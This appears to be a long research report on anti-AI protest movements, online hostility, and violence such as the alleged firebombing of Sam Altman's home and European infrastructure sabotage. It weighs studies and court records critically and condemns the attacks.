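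In a 2024 study, Markus Ostarek and colleagues found something similar outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, spent a week disrupting London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to support and identify more with Friends of the Earth, a much milder organisation. The study had no comparison group that had missed the protests, so something else in the news could have affected both awareness of Just Stop Oil and attitudes to Friends of the Earth.

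If the same is true of AI, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban would do little to help PauseAI, but its blockades might make PauseAI's marches look sensible. The effect is probably small so far, because most people have never heard of Stop AI. It chained the doors of an empty office, whereas Just Stop Oil held up thousands of drivers and was in the news all week.

People also have to be able to tell the two groups apart. Friends of the Earth and Just Stop Oil have different names and histories, but PauseAI and Stop AI sound alike, and Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI. Someone who half remembers a headline about threats to OpenAI could easily blame the wrong group. PauseAI therefore has good reason to keep its distance from Stop AI in public, even if it privately benefits from the contrast. The Center for AI Safety was similarly cautious in 2025. It hired the podcast host John Sherman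 to run its public engagement, then quickly parted ways with him when it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the danger.

Neither study measured whether governments changed their policies or tested how people would react to a real attack on someone. Participants read a short description of a radical group and filled in a questionnaire, which is very different from being an OpenAI employee whose office has just locked its doors.

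## What happens in the online communities?

Activists, artists and the neighbours of data centres mostly gather in different places online, and they use them for different things.

| Place | What people mainly do there | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Activists' Discord servers (group chat rooms) | Divide up work, discuss news, welcome newcomers | Anyone who joins, if the server is public |
| LessWrong and similar forums | Argue at length about AI risk and what to do about it | Anyone |
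| Anti-AI subreddits (themed forums on Reddit) | Complain, mock AI-generated content, insult its fans | Anyone |
| Artists' networks | Complain about the use of their work, swap ways to protect it | Mostly anyone |
| Local Facebook groups | Share news of a planned data centre and the dates of meetings | Often members only |
| TikTok, Instagram, X and iFunny (a meme app) | Watch, joke and comment, sometimes in praise of attackers | Mostly anyone |
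| Extremist channels on Telegram (a messaging service) | Praise and encourage violence | Varies |

One person may use several of these communities. Daniel Moreno-Gama, who is accused of attacking Sam Altman's home, posted on both PauseAI's Discord server and Stop AI's forum. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he wrote 34 messages on its server in about two years. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. On Stop AI's forum, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. According to Duffy's CNN report, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, the group says it told him yes and he then stopped posting. Moderators can keep talk of violence out of a forum, but they have little influence over someone who leaves it.

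PauseAI argues that without peaceful organisations, desperate people would be alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* describes the community it wants as "open, respectful and welcoming". Such a community may well hold some people back, but Moreno-Gama's case is a poor test because he was barely involved in the group.

LessWrong users argued about violence after the attack. *You can't trust violence*, a post written in response, answers the taunt that anyone who really believed AI could kill everyone would be bombing AI companies. The writer denounces such attacks but thinks a government could legitimately use force to prevent everyone's death.

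Artists also give each other practical help. Many discuss image cloaking, which changes a picture in ways people barely notice but that interfere with an AI model trained on it.

### How hostile are the anti-AI forums?

The most detailed measurements come from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits between the release of ChatGPT and June 2026. Fifteen of the subreddits opposed AI, four supported it, two were for debate between the sides and four were for general discussion. An AI model labelled posts as toxic if they were "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" enough to make people want to leave. The researchers checked its labels against their own reading of 766 posts. The model found 79% of the posts they considered toxic, and they agreed with 73% of its toxic labels.

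In the 21 subreddits devoted to the conflict over AI, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. Anti-AI subreddits were no more toxic than pro-AI ones (29.1% compared with 35.6%, a difference that could be due to chance). People set up many of these subreddits to argue, so the high overall rate is unsurprising.

Much of the toxicity was aimed at other users. In the anti-AI subreddits, 46.5% of toxic posts, or about one in seven of all posts, attacked people who support AI. In the pro-AI subreddits, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked AI's opponents. In some forums, toxic posts mostly targeted AI systems. The share was 84.1% in r/clankers, which is named after a slur for robots.

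The conflict has grown without becoming much more toxic. The 21 subreddits had 124 posts with enough text to analyse in January 2023 and 4,712 in January 2026. The share of toxic posts rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024 and has been fairly stable since.

The study did not count threats, and a toxic post is not necessarily a threat. It identified 3,312 posts that proposed or discussed action against AI. The most common subject of these posts was image cloaking in the subreddits devoted to the conflict, while in the general ones it was software that detects AI-written text, often in schoolwork.

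People who posted about such actions were more likely than others to have posted something toxic (27.4% against 11.4%), but mainly because they posted more. After adjusting for how often people posted and in which subreddit, Zhang and colleagues found that people who posted about such actions had about 30% lower odds of posting something toxic. Among people who did both, the toxic posts did not tend to come first, which is evidence against the idea that people rant for a while and then act. But cloaking a picture is so different from attacking a person that we can infer little about violence from this finding.

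### How many posts threaten violence?

The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (November 2025) reported that online threats to sabotage data centres had "proliferated" over the previous year, but gave no numbers. Calls to destroy the centres before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common messages. Commenters often named chief executives and mentioned their wealth, and they frequently abused Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk.

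In July 2026 the Soufan Center published the results of a year spent monitoring discussion of data centres, mostly on X and Reddit. Its researchers used automated searches and also collected posts by hand. They found hundreds of posts and comments with threatening language, ranging from harassment to threats of direct violence. These were a small fraction of the opposition they saw, and came in bursts that died away. Most of the direct threats were against infrastructure. A small minority of posts threatened council members, planning commissions or the companies building the centres.

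The Center did not publish an exact count of threats or the total number of posts, so nobody can calculate what share of posts were threats or tell whether threats grew faster than the overall discussion. Its focus on data centres may also explain why it found so few threats against people. Someone who threatened an AI executive out of fear of extinction, without mentioning data centres, would probably not appear in the results.

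Even a small share of posts can do harm. In May 2026 the treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan, where a company was building a contested data centre, resigned and cited death threats.

Most of the discussion was about electricity and water. It surged in April 2026 and stayed higher afterwards, and each new story spread further than similar ones had earlier in the year. In late May, for example, many people shared claims that construction of a Meta data centre had polluted drinking water in Georgia, after Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez visited residents there and brought a jar of brown water to a congressional hearing. The Soufan Center thinks stories about undrinkable water and lost homes have the greatest potential to radicalise people, though its data show only that such stories spread.

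*The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) studied 86 weeks of debate about data centres on Reddit. Posts against data centres outnumbered posts in favour by 2.6 to 1, close to the balance in the Quinnipiac poll on local data centres. But the posts against drew 8.5 times as many comments, so someone scrolling through the busiest threads would think opinion is more one-sided than it is.

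They sorted the opponents' arguments into four groups. The largest (42.8%) was about the resources data centres consume, and the second largest (34.2%) was about secrecy and how officials choose sites. Quinnipiac's list of reasons covered electricity, water and noise but not secrecy, so it missed a complaint that many people raise in their own words.

### Why posts are weak evidence

Researchers often find posts by searching for keywords, but this can miss most of the relevant ones. Zhang and colleagues considered using a list of terms such as "AI slop" and "luddite", but it matched only 113 of 382 posts from the subreddits devoted to the conflict, because people often conveyed their meaning through memes, images or the name of the forum. The researchers therefore kept every post. The Soufan Center did use a keyword query, and some of the people it was looking for had misspelled words like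 "arson" or used emojis to get past moderators. Keyword searches can also return harmless posts, as a search for "fire" might.

It is hard to tell who is joking. People posted animated pictures of guillotines and bombs under announcements of new data centres, with no clear sign of what they intended. Some use "luigi-ed" to mean killed, after Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. The Soufan Center judged that most uses of such slang were not credible threats. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* warns against treating hostile comments as plans or dismissing them all. It recommends looking for a specific target and signs of preparation.

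Deleting posts also distorts the record. After the attack on Altman's home, a PauseAI moderator banned the suspect and began removing his messages, as usual, but stopped when the group realised that investigators might need them. Moderators probably remove the worst posts first, so researchers who arrive later see a politer forum than its members did. Zhang and colleagues analysed only 64,776 of the 166,045 posts from the 21 subreddits because they excluded deleted posts and those with little or no text. They did not examine images or measure toxicity in comments.

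Researchers cannot easily search private chats or members-only Facebook groups either. These might hide people planning violence, or just long discussions of planning law.

A few people can make a movement look bigger than it is in a public forum. In one subreddit about a tool for feeding faulty material to AI companies, the tool's developer wrote more than half of the posts.

### How people reacted to the attack on Altman

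Many people online cheered the attack of 10 April 2026. *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house* (Roytburg, 2026) found that comments on Instagram and TikTok mostly supported the attacker. One person wrote, "Finally some good news on my feed". On X, several people called the attack "justified", and one called the attacker and Mangione "heroes". *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) quotes someone who thought the attack "should be a nightly occurrence".

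Other posts were harder to interpret. Duffy quotes one from an anti-AI Reddit group predicting that such episodes would become much more common if the push for AI continued. The writer could have meant this as a threat, a warning or a lament.

People who worry about extinction from AI generally condemned the attack. The newsletter writer thezvi collected some of their responses in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. Nathan Calvin, for example, said that nobody could normalise or justify such an attack, whatever their disagreements with Altman or OpenAI.

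Roytburg saw a generational divide, because older commentators mostly expressed sympathy for Altman. But she was comparing professional commentators, who have reputations to protect, with people leaving short comments on TikTok, so some of the difference may be due to the setting rather than age.

These reports give examples, and a reporter looking for shocking comments can find some after almost any attack. Researchers have measured the reaction to other attacks more systematically, and their results differ. *Sympathy over Polarization* (2025), a computational study of posts about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, found mostly expressions of support, such as "Pray for Trump". NCRI's *Killing With Applause* (2024) found a wave of memes glorifying the killer after Thompson's death. The memes and threats against other chief executives spread faster after Mangione's arrest.

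Altman is probably more like Thompson than Trump in this respect, since he runs a company that many people resent and does not have a large, devoted following. Approving comments were therefore plausibly common, but we cannot tell from them how many people approved, because those who were horrified or did not care had little reason to comment under a TikTok video.

### Kaczynski as a meme

Theodore Kaczynski has also found new admirers online. The Accelerationism Research Consortium's *Eco-Fascism, Accelerationism, and Schizoposting* reports that posts about him have increased both in small extremist circles on Telegram and on iFunny, Reddit, TikTok and X. The posts seem to appeal to young people who feel that smartphones, social media or AI have harmed them.

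Some of these posts reach a large audience. In spring 2026, the authorities in Rome detained a man for allegedly planning terrorist acts influenced by Kaczynski. According to Lubrano, he allegedly ran an Instagram page that expressed extremist views and had more than 200,000 followers.

Those followers do not necessarily support terrorism. A teenager may share a picture of Kaczynski because she hates her phone, because she finds it funny to quote a murderer, or because she agrees with him. Since these motives are hard to tell apart, a committed extremist can post alongside her without standing out.

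### Can these places change their members?

In GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published in November, extremism researcher Jordyn Abrams argues from example cases that anti-technology posts may open a path to violence. Such cases can show that the path exists, but not how many people read the same posts without becoming violent. Abrams made a similar point in June about the shooting at an Indianapolis councillor's home. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) notes that many of his constituents loudly opposed the data centre he had backed, but only one turned to violence.

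Social proof is one of several ways researchers have proposed that online communities might change people. People judge what is normal by what others do and approve of, so a newcomer who sees a violent joke get hundreds of likes may conclude that everyone agrees with it. Earlier work on political subreddits, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that each forum has its own norms about rudeness. Toxicity also varies widely among the subreddits about AI. But none of this is evidence about violence, and rude people may simply choose rude forums. To test whether forums change people, researchers could follow newcomers and see whether their posts change after they join.

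Irony might work more gradually. A joke about killing an executive lets someone try out an idea and disown it if others object, and with repetition the idea may stop shocking people. The Soufan Center found violent slang and memes of this kind, but only in a small fraction of posts against data centres. Its findings do not show that anyone began by joking and later became serious.

There is better evidence from outside the anti-AI movement that celebrating attackers can inspire others. Moonshot's *Online Threats Real World Violence In The United States* describes a series of young attackers in 2024 and 2025 who followed, cited or imitated one another. Minutes before an attack in Austria, one of them posted a photograph copying an earlier attacker's pose. On Terrorgram, a network of white supremacist Telegram channels, members called mass shooters "saints", according to *The Rise and Fall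 of Terrorgram*. In the anti-AI case, people have praised an attacker, and Moreno-Gama had himself talked about "Luigi-ing" tech executives. Lubrano warns that the attack on Altman's home could also inspire future imitators.

People may also drift from large, moderated forums to smaller, more extreme groups where nobody contradicts them, especially if moderators ban anyone who mentions violence. The clearest example fits only partly, because Stop AI's founders left PauseAI for a smaller group that allowed lawbreaking but not violence. Moreno-Gama does not fit the pattern well either, since he was still posting on PauseAI's public server in the weeks before the attack.

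Extreme material can also spread from small groups to a wider audience, as Kaczynski memes have. ISD's *TikTok and the mainstreaming of the True Crime Community* (2026) found that violent content from online fans of mass killers reached more people after users moved from Tumblr, a blogging site, to TikTok. Attacks linked to this community rose sharply over the same period. The move may not have caused the rise, but it is a reason to watch mainstream platforms as well as small groups.

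Existing extremist movements may also try to recruit people who are angry about AI. NYU Stern's *Digital Aftershocks* monitored far-right, far-left, violent Islamist and nihilistic communities from March to June 2025. It found that extremists of all four kinds used high-profile incidents to spread division and violent rhetoric, according to Washington Square News (2025), a student newspaper. An attack on an AI executive, or a bitter fight over a data centre, would give them a similar opportunity.

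Abrams distinguishes people whose whole aim is to destroy technology from extremists who add hostility to technology to other beliefs. The second group could appeal to someone who is angry about AI but has never thought about an ideology such as white nationalism. The Soufan Center has found overlap between comments calling for violence against AI and other forms of extremism, including eco-extremism and accelerationism, the belief that violence should hasten society's collapse. This overlap could mean that extremists are recruiting opponents of AI, or that people who were already extremists have become hostile to AI too.

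## What violence has there been, and what beliefs lay behind it?

Extremists were attacking scientists and laboratories decades before today's anti-AI movements. *Beyond Misuse*, Veilleux-Lepage's article describing the accountability gap, lists as one precedent the arsons of the Earth Liberation Front, a network of radical environmentalists, in the 1990s and 2000s. Theodore Kaczynski began his attacks earlier, and he has admirers today in movements that otherwise have little in common.

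### Kaczynski's argument

Kaczynski taught mathematics at Berkeley before moving to a cabin in Montana. From 1978 he killed three people and injured 23 with bombs. His targets included computer scientists, geneticists and airline executives. In 1995 he offered to stop killing if a major newspaper published his long essay on industrial society, and the *Washington Post* printed it. His brother recognised the ideas, and the FBI arrested Kaczynski in 1996. He died in prison in 2023.

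His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People need goals that take real effort, and they need to reach some of them through their own decisions.
2. Industrial society denies most people this. Staying alive is easy for anyone who obeys, while distant organisations control much of what else matters. People fill the gap with careers and hobbies that don't really satisfy them.
3. Bad rulers are not the cause. A complex technological system works only if it regulates people's behaviour closely, so any government would have to restrict freedom.
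4. Reform cannot fix this. The parts of the system depend on one another, so society can't keep modern medicine and drop the rest. Each new technology also looks worth having by itself. Cars were optional at first, but then cities changed until many people could not manage without one.
5. If the system survives, it will eventually alter human beings to suit its needs, for example with drugs or genetic engineering.
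6. Its collapse would cause great suffering, but a later collapse would cause more, because the system would be bigger. People who value freedom should therefore destroy it soon.

Many peaceful people share some of these beliefs. Kaczynski took much of his thinking from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who never advocated bombing.

The main objection is that step 4 is false, because governments have restricted some technologies while keeping others. They agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, they took lead out of petrol, and many of them banned human cloning, but people still have refrigerators, cars and fertility clinics. Kaczynski expected any limit to give way in the end, because technology keeps advancing and people get tired of resisting it. He may be right about some limits, but nobody can test the general claim, since a limit that has held so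 far could still fail later. A limit that holds for a century is also worth having even if it eventually fails.

Even someone who accepts the other steps has reason to reject step 6, because most of the world's eight billion people depend on industrial farming and destroying the system would kill a great many of them. Kaczynski knew this and thought freedom was worth those deaths, although most of the victims would never have agreed. He also accepted that the survivors might industrialise again, and left that problem for people at the time to deal with.

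Kaczynski also wrote about AI. He suggested that people might hand more and more decisions to machines until society became too complicated for humans to run, and that switching the machines off would then amount to suicide. Some AI researchers now have a similar worry, but they mostly want to keep people in charge of the machines, whereas Kaczynski wanted to get rid of both the machines and the power stations.

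### Three movements that want different things

Most violence against technology since Kaczynski's arrest has come from people with a wider ideology. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) focuses on three milieus: insurrectionary anarchism, eco-extremism and eco-fascism. People in all three tend to see technology as a single self-sustaining system, which Lubrano calls a "mega-machine", with human beings as its cogs. They regard some devices as more harmful than others, and AI has become a favourite target partly because it symbolises the whole system so well.

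Insurrectionary anarchists want to abolish the state, capitalism and other forms of hierarchy, and they favour attacks by small independent groups over building a party or waiting for a mass uprising. They object to technology largely because of whom it serves. They speak of a "prison-society", in which a technological elite uses machines to watch and control everyone else. In 2012 the Informal Anarchist Federation wounded the chief executive of an Italian nuclear engineering group. In 2022 anarchists in Grenoble cut power to thousands of people because they objected to two companies that made electronic components and semiconductors.

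Eco-extremists put wild nature first and generally do not promise a better human society. The best-known group, Individualists Tending to the Wild, appeared in Mexico in 2011. Its ideas were at first close to Kaczynski's, but it later rejected his hope of revolution and the belief that humanity deserves saving. Lubrano attributes to it the 2011 killing of a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico and a parcel bomb sent in 2017 to the home of Óscar Landerretche, then head of the Chilean mining company Codelco. The network has claimed 48 attacks, though some of these claims may be false. It seems to have become less active in recent years.

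Eco-fascists want a racially defined people to live on land they regard as rightfully theirs. They blame immigration and overpopulation for damage to nature, and they think industrial society has cut their people off from the soil. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 described himself as an eco-fascist, though his victims had nothing to do with technology. Lubrano also connects the far right with attacks on phone masts in Canada, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. But many of the people who burned British masts in 2020 believed a conspiracy theory that 5G signals caused or spread Covid-19, and a person can believe that without being a fascist.

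Someone who wants to save humanity from AI has a different aim from insurrectionary anarchists, eco-fascists and eco-extremists. She may like vaccines, cheap flights and her phone, and may even want more AI that she considers safe. If every company and government verifiably stopped trying to build superintelligence, she would have what she wanted. The anarchist would still object to the police, the banks and the army, and the eco-fascist would still want his neighbours deported. A committed eco-extremist might not see human extinction as a loss.

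The attack on Sam Altman's home is hard to classify. It counts as anti-technology extremism if the term covers violence against people motivated by hatred of a single technology. But Lubrano also proposes a stricter description, in which extremists see technology as one complex system that threatens both humanity and the planet. Fear of extinction from AI has the same apocalyptic urgency, but it does not require hostility to technology in general. Lubrano deals with this by treating the attack as the act of someone without ties to a particular ideology or network.

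### The record since 2024

The table lists the main attacks, one alleged plot and one set of threats between March 2024 and May 2026. Most of the European details come from Lubrano, who describes the incidents as fragmented and geographically scattered, with some coordination but no single campaign.

| Date | Place | What happened | Stated or alleged motive | Responsibility and legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
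| March 2024 | Grünheide, near Berlin | Sabotage of the power supply stopped production at Tesla's factory for several days. Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros | Tesla's use of land, resources and labour | The Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network, claimed it |
| May 2025 | Cannes, France | Arson affected about 160,000 homes during the film festival | The festival and technology factories in the area | The attackers issued a statement |
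| September 2025 | Adlershof, Berlin | Arson cut power to tens of thousands of households, some for days, and cost tens of millions of euros | Hostility to a technology park | Lubrano attributes it to anarchists |
| November 2025 | Meudon, France | Arson at the building site of an AI data centre | The owner's alleged part in surveillance and the war in Gaza | An anarchist cell claimed it |
| January 2026 | Berlin | Arson left 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses without power | Fossil fuels and the electricity that AI consumes | The Vulkangruppe claimed it |
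| 3 April 2026 | Rome | An alleged plot, with no attack | Anarcho-primitivism, which favours a return to pre-industrial life | Police arrested a 26-year-old man |
| 6 April 2026 | Indianapolis | Shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor | Reportedly a planned data centre | Lubrano names no suspect |
| 6–7 April 2026 | Pisa, Italy, and around Bourges, France | Attacks on the building site of a research centre and on electrical sites supplying arms factories | Links between technology, research and war | Anarchist cells claimed both |
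| 10 April 2026 | San Francisco | A petrol bomb at Altman's home, then an attempt to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt | Fear that AI will cause human extinction | Daniel Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to state charges and also faces federal ones |
| 12 April 2026 | San Francisco | Gunfire near Altman's home | Unproven | Police arrested two people |
| May 2026 | Saline Township, Michigan | The treasurer resigned, citing death threats | A data centre under construction | The report of threats rests on the treasurer's account |

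The European attackers mostly damaged property and usually explained their reasons afterwards. AI was often one of many grievances. The group that set the fire in Meudon also complained about surveillance, border control and Gaza, and would probably have objected to the building's owner whatever the building was used for. The Vulkangruppe has carried out at least 13 attacks on technological infrastructure since 2011, more than a decade before most people had heard of generative AI. For groups like these, AI looks more like a new target than the original motive for their attacks.

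Damage to property can still put people in danger. The Vulkangruppe attacked Berlin's power supply in January to target the fossil fuel industry, and said it was protecting the Earth and those who live on it. The attack left tens of thousands of people without electricity in midwinter, which could have endangered anyone who relied on medical equipment at home.

Sabotage can also be hard to separate from lawful protest that happens at the same time. In spring 2025 anarchists called for attacks on Tesla, and people damaged dealerships in cities including Toulouse, Lyon, Rome, Berlin and Dresden. Meanwhile, a movement called Tesla Takedown was protesting against Elon Musk's work for the American government. Lubrano thinks the shared timing and target blurred the line between the attacks and the protests, but protesting lawfully did not make someone responsible for the attacks.

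The American incidents of April 2026 happened closer to people than most of the European ones did, at or near the homes of named individuals. No organisation is known to have planned them. In early May, The Soufan Center (2026) counted two incidents in the previous month in which people planned and carried out violent or intimidating acts against symbolic targets. It probably counted the shooting at Gibson's home and the attack on Altman's, but not the gunfire of 12 April.

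The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) reports that someone fired a gun near the house early on a Sunday morning, two days after the firebombing, and that the suspects were separate from Moreno-Gama. The timing alone does not show a connection with AI, because people fire guns in American cities for many reasons. Unless evidence of an anti-AI motive emerges, this incident does not belong in a count of anti-AI attacks.

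The table omits the threat that Sam Kirchner allegedly made against OpenAI's staff in November 2025, because the accounts conflict. Callers reported a threat to the police, but Stop AI said, in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, that it was "unaware of any specific threat that has been issued", though it was worried enough to warn the companies. The callers may have known something that the group did not, or may have reported the group's fears as a threat.

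Earlier attacks were deadlier than recent ones. Kaczynski killed three people and the Mexican eco-extremists killed at least one, whereas Lubrano mentions no deaths in the incidents he describes from 2024 to 2026. However, a petrol bomb or a bullet fired at a house could easily have killed someone.

### The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama

The attack on Altman's home is the clearest case of alleged violence by someone who feared extinction from AI, because the suspect had written so much about that fear. He is from Spring, a suburb of Houston. His public defender, Diamond Ward, describes him as an ordinary young man who went to community college, worked at a pizzeria and had no criminal record before his mental health declined, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*.

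PauseAI says he did not take part in its campaigns, attend its events or receive any support from it. Goldman reports that both PauseAI and Stop AI deny he was ever a member. On PauseAI's Discord server he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the *Dune* novels, in which humanity had long ago risen up and destroyed its thinking machines. Many science fiction fans would choose a name like that without meaning anything by it.

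In early December 2025 he wrote on the server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that a moderator replied that calls for violence would lead to a ban. The message was ambiguous, as PauseAI said, because PauseAI itself tells people that time is short and that they should act, by which it means joining a protest or writing to a politician. The moderator evidently noticed that "actually" might mean something else. A warning was a reasonable response at the time to one sentence from someone who had not mentioned violence, though the message looks sinister after the attack.

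Between January and March 2026 he published six long essays on Substack, a newsletter platform. In one, he compared the arrival of advanced AI to contact between stronger and weaker civilisations, which had often ended in conquest and genocide. He blamed "a few insecure men at the top" for making the choice for everyone, and asked whether people should just let it happen. He described two ideal figures, the Martyr and the Warrior, and wrote that the Warrior would kill for his ideas as well as die for them. He asked readers to follow the spirit of these figures and told them, "We are worth fighting for."

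His other writing was similar. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* finds that his tone hardened over time, and quotes him calling the development of AI "a race to the grave". He made his remark about "Luigi'ing" chief executives in a podcast interview months before the attack, according to Lubrano. But his lawyer has said that he publicly advocated peaceful measures, according to Rodriguez. He posted for two years and could have expressed both views, and a few quotations chosen after an arrest are a poor guide to how often he expressed each.

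Prosecutors allege that he spent weeks planning, rented a car, obtained a gun and travelled from Texas to San Francisco to kill Altman. At about 3:30 or 4 a.m. on 10 April he allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the house, starting a fire on top of the driveway gate. Security staff put it out. Less than an hour later, about three miles away, he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. The police arrested him there.

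The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home was carrying a document that advocated killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026). Prosecutors say it contained names and addresses, an admission of the attempt on Altman's life, an appeal for others to join in and a discussion of "our impending extinction". *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) quotes a line in which he allegedly wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, "then I must lead by example". This closely matches what anarchists have long called propaganda of the deed, an attack meant to inspire imitators, though he could have taken the idea from Mangione's case instead.

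The document ended with a letter to Altman, which said that if he survived "by some miracle", he should take that as a sign from God to redeem himself. Prosecutors say the suspect also emailed a version of the document to representatives of his former college that day.

Altman at first linked the attack to a critical profile of him that *The New Yorker* had published a few days earlier. The profile is unlikely to have been the main cause, because the essays were already online when it appeared. The essays also suggest that the suspect cared more about AI itself than about Altman's character, although the "insecure men" presumably included Altman.

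The defence lawyer, Ward, attributes the attack to acute psychosis. She says her client started seeing a psychiatrist in February, in the middle of the three months in which he published the essays, and has received more than one diagnosis. She also argues that prosecutors have overcharged him. According to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), she called the case "a property crime at best" because nobody was injured. Her colleague Nuha Abusamra asked whether prosecutors would treat it the same way if the alleged victim were not a billionaire.

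Prosecutor Heather Trevisan called that suggestion offensive and said it was "frankly luck" that nobody died. She alleged that he had wanted to kill the people in the house, either with the fire or after it drove them outside. She also complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. Ward replied that she had handed over what she intended to use, and that the prosecution was not yet entitled to more.

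A belief about AI and a mental illness can both contribute to an attack. A person may adopt a widely shared fear while well and act on it while ill, or the illness may change what the fear means to him. The diagnoses and the essays date from the same months, so the published evidence cannot show how much each contributed in this case. Judge Kenneth Wine did not have to decide this at the bail hearing in May. He said it was extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently", and accepted that the defendant might be seriously ill. He kept him in jail because he found clear and convincing evidence that the defendant was dangerous.

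Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder. He also faces two federal charges, attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. In July the state court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment in place of ordinary prosecution. His lawyers were not asking for diversion at that stage, according to ABC7 San Francisco. At that time, a preliminary hearing was set for August, in which a judge considers whether there is enough evidence for a trial. He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

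### What counts as anti-AI violence?

The United States Attorney, Craig Missakian, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. Motive matters to anyone counting attacks as well as to a court, because someone who fears AI can commit a violent act without trying to do anything about AI.

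The Zizians are a small group named after their leader, who is known online as Ziz. The group grew out of the Bay Area's rationalist community, where many people worry about extinction from AI. Its members shared that worry and also held strong views on veganism and the theory of rational choice. Investigators have linked people in or near the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. The dead were a landlord in California, the parents of an associate in Pennsylvania, a Border Patrol agent in Vermont and two associates of the group. Prosecutors have brought charges over several of these deaths.

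None of these victims was developing AI, and killing a landlord does not slow its development. The case therefore counts as violence by people who have worried about AI, but not as violence against AI. It is still relevant to the study of how tight, isolated groups become dangerous. An attacker who firebombed an AI laboratory because he had lost his job would be committing violence against AI, even if he had never read about superintelligence.

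The shooting in Indianapolis is harder to classify. If the reported motive is right, someone fired at an elected official's home because of a data centre. But many people oppose data centres for reasons that have little to do with AI, and the shooter may have had no opinion about AI. It seems reasonable to count the case as violence over AI infrastructure, but not to use it as evidence about the fear of extinction.

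Larger acts of sabotage are also hard to classify. As the 2024 Paris Olympics opened, attackers disrupted high-speed railway lines, affecting about 800,000 passengers. An email sent a few days later called the Games a "testing ground" for mass policing. Lubrano thinks this concern may have been linked to AI surveillance at the event. That is possible, but counting every attack by people who disliked surveillance would make anti-AI violence look far more common than it is.

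Five months before the attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco, the Soufan Center (2025) expected any violence against AI to come from such a mixture of personal grievances, economic pressures and ideologies that might seem incompatible. Researchers who sort attacks by ideology will have trouble classifying such cases. Lubrano points out that they have often classified even Kaczynski under environmentalism.

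Nobody has yet built a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, so it is hard to say whether they are becoming more common. Lubrano thinks they are continuing to escalate and expects more sabotage. His list of recent cases is alarming, but he compiled it because attacks seemed to be increasing, so it cannot show that they are. To help answer the question, he wants researchers to reclassify the attacks in existing databases.

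Existing databases give some sense of scale. *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (McCabe, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used a record of 750 terrorist attacks and plots in the country between 1994 and July 2025. An incident counted if people outside government used or threatened violence to pursue a political goal and were trying to affect more people than their immediate victims. The attack on Altman's home would count if prosecutors are right about the document, but the killing of the Zizians' landlord apparently would not.

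McCabe found that left-wing violence had risen over the previous decade, though from very low levels. Jensen and Cooter (2025), in *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence*, replied that the analysis had "fatal" flaws and risked feeding false narratives. Such disputes are likely when there are so few incidents. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counted seven incidents connected with traditionally left-wing causes in 2025, up from two in 2024. Reclassifying three or four cases would remove most of that rise, and there are even fewer cases of anti-AI violence.

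*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, October 2026) compares the attacks so far with how other terrorist causes began. The comparison is useful because it is hard to predict from the first few attacks for a new cause whether more will follow. Some causes attract imitators and organisations, while others never grow beyond one or two people.

ISD counted 74 extremist or grievance-based attacks and plots of all kinds in the United States in 2025. Seven were by people seeking revenge on particular individuals or groups, with no wider political aim. Some attacks on technology executives could also fit this category. Three incidents in April 2026 could be called anti-AI, including the gunfire with no known motive. That is about 4% of the 2025 total, but all three happened within a week.

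## How does someone move from protest to violence?

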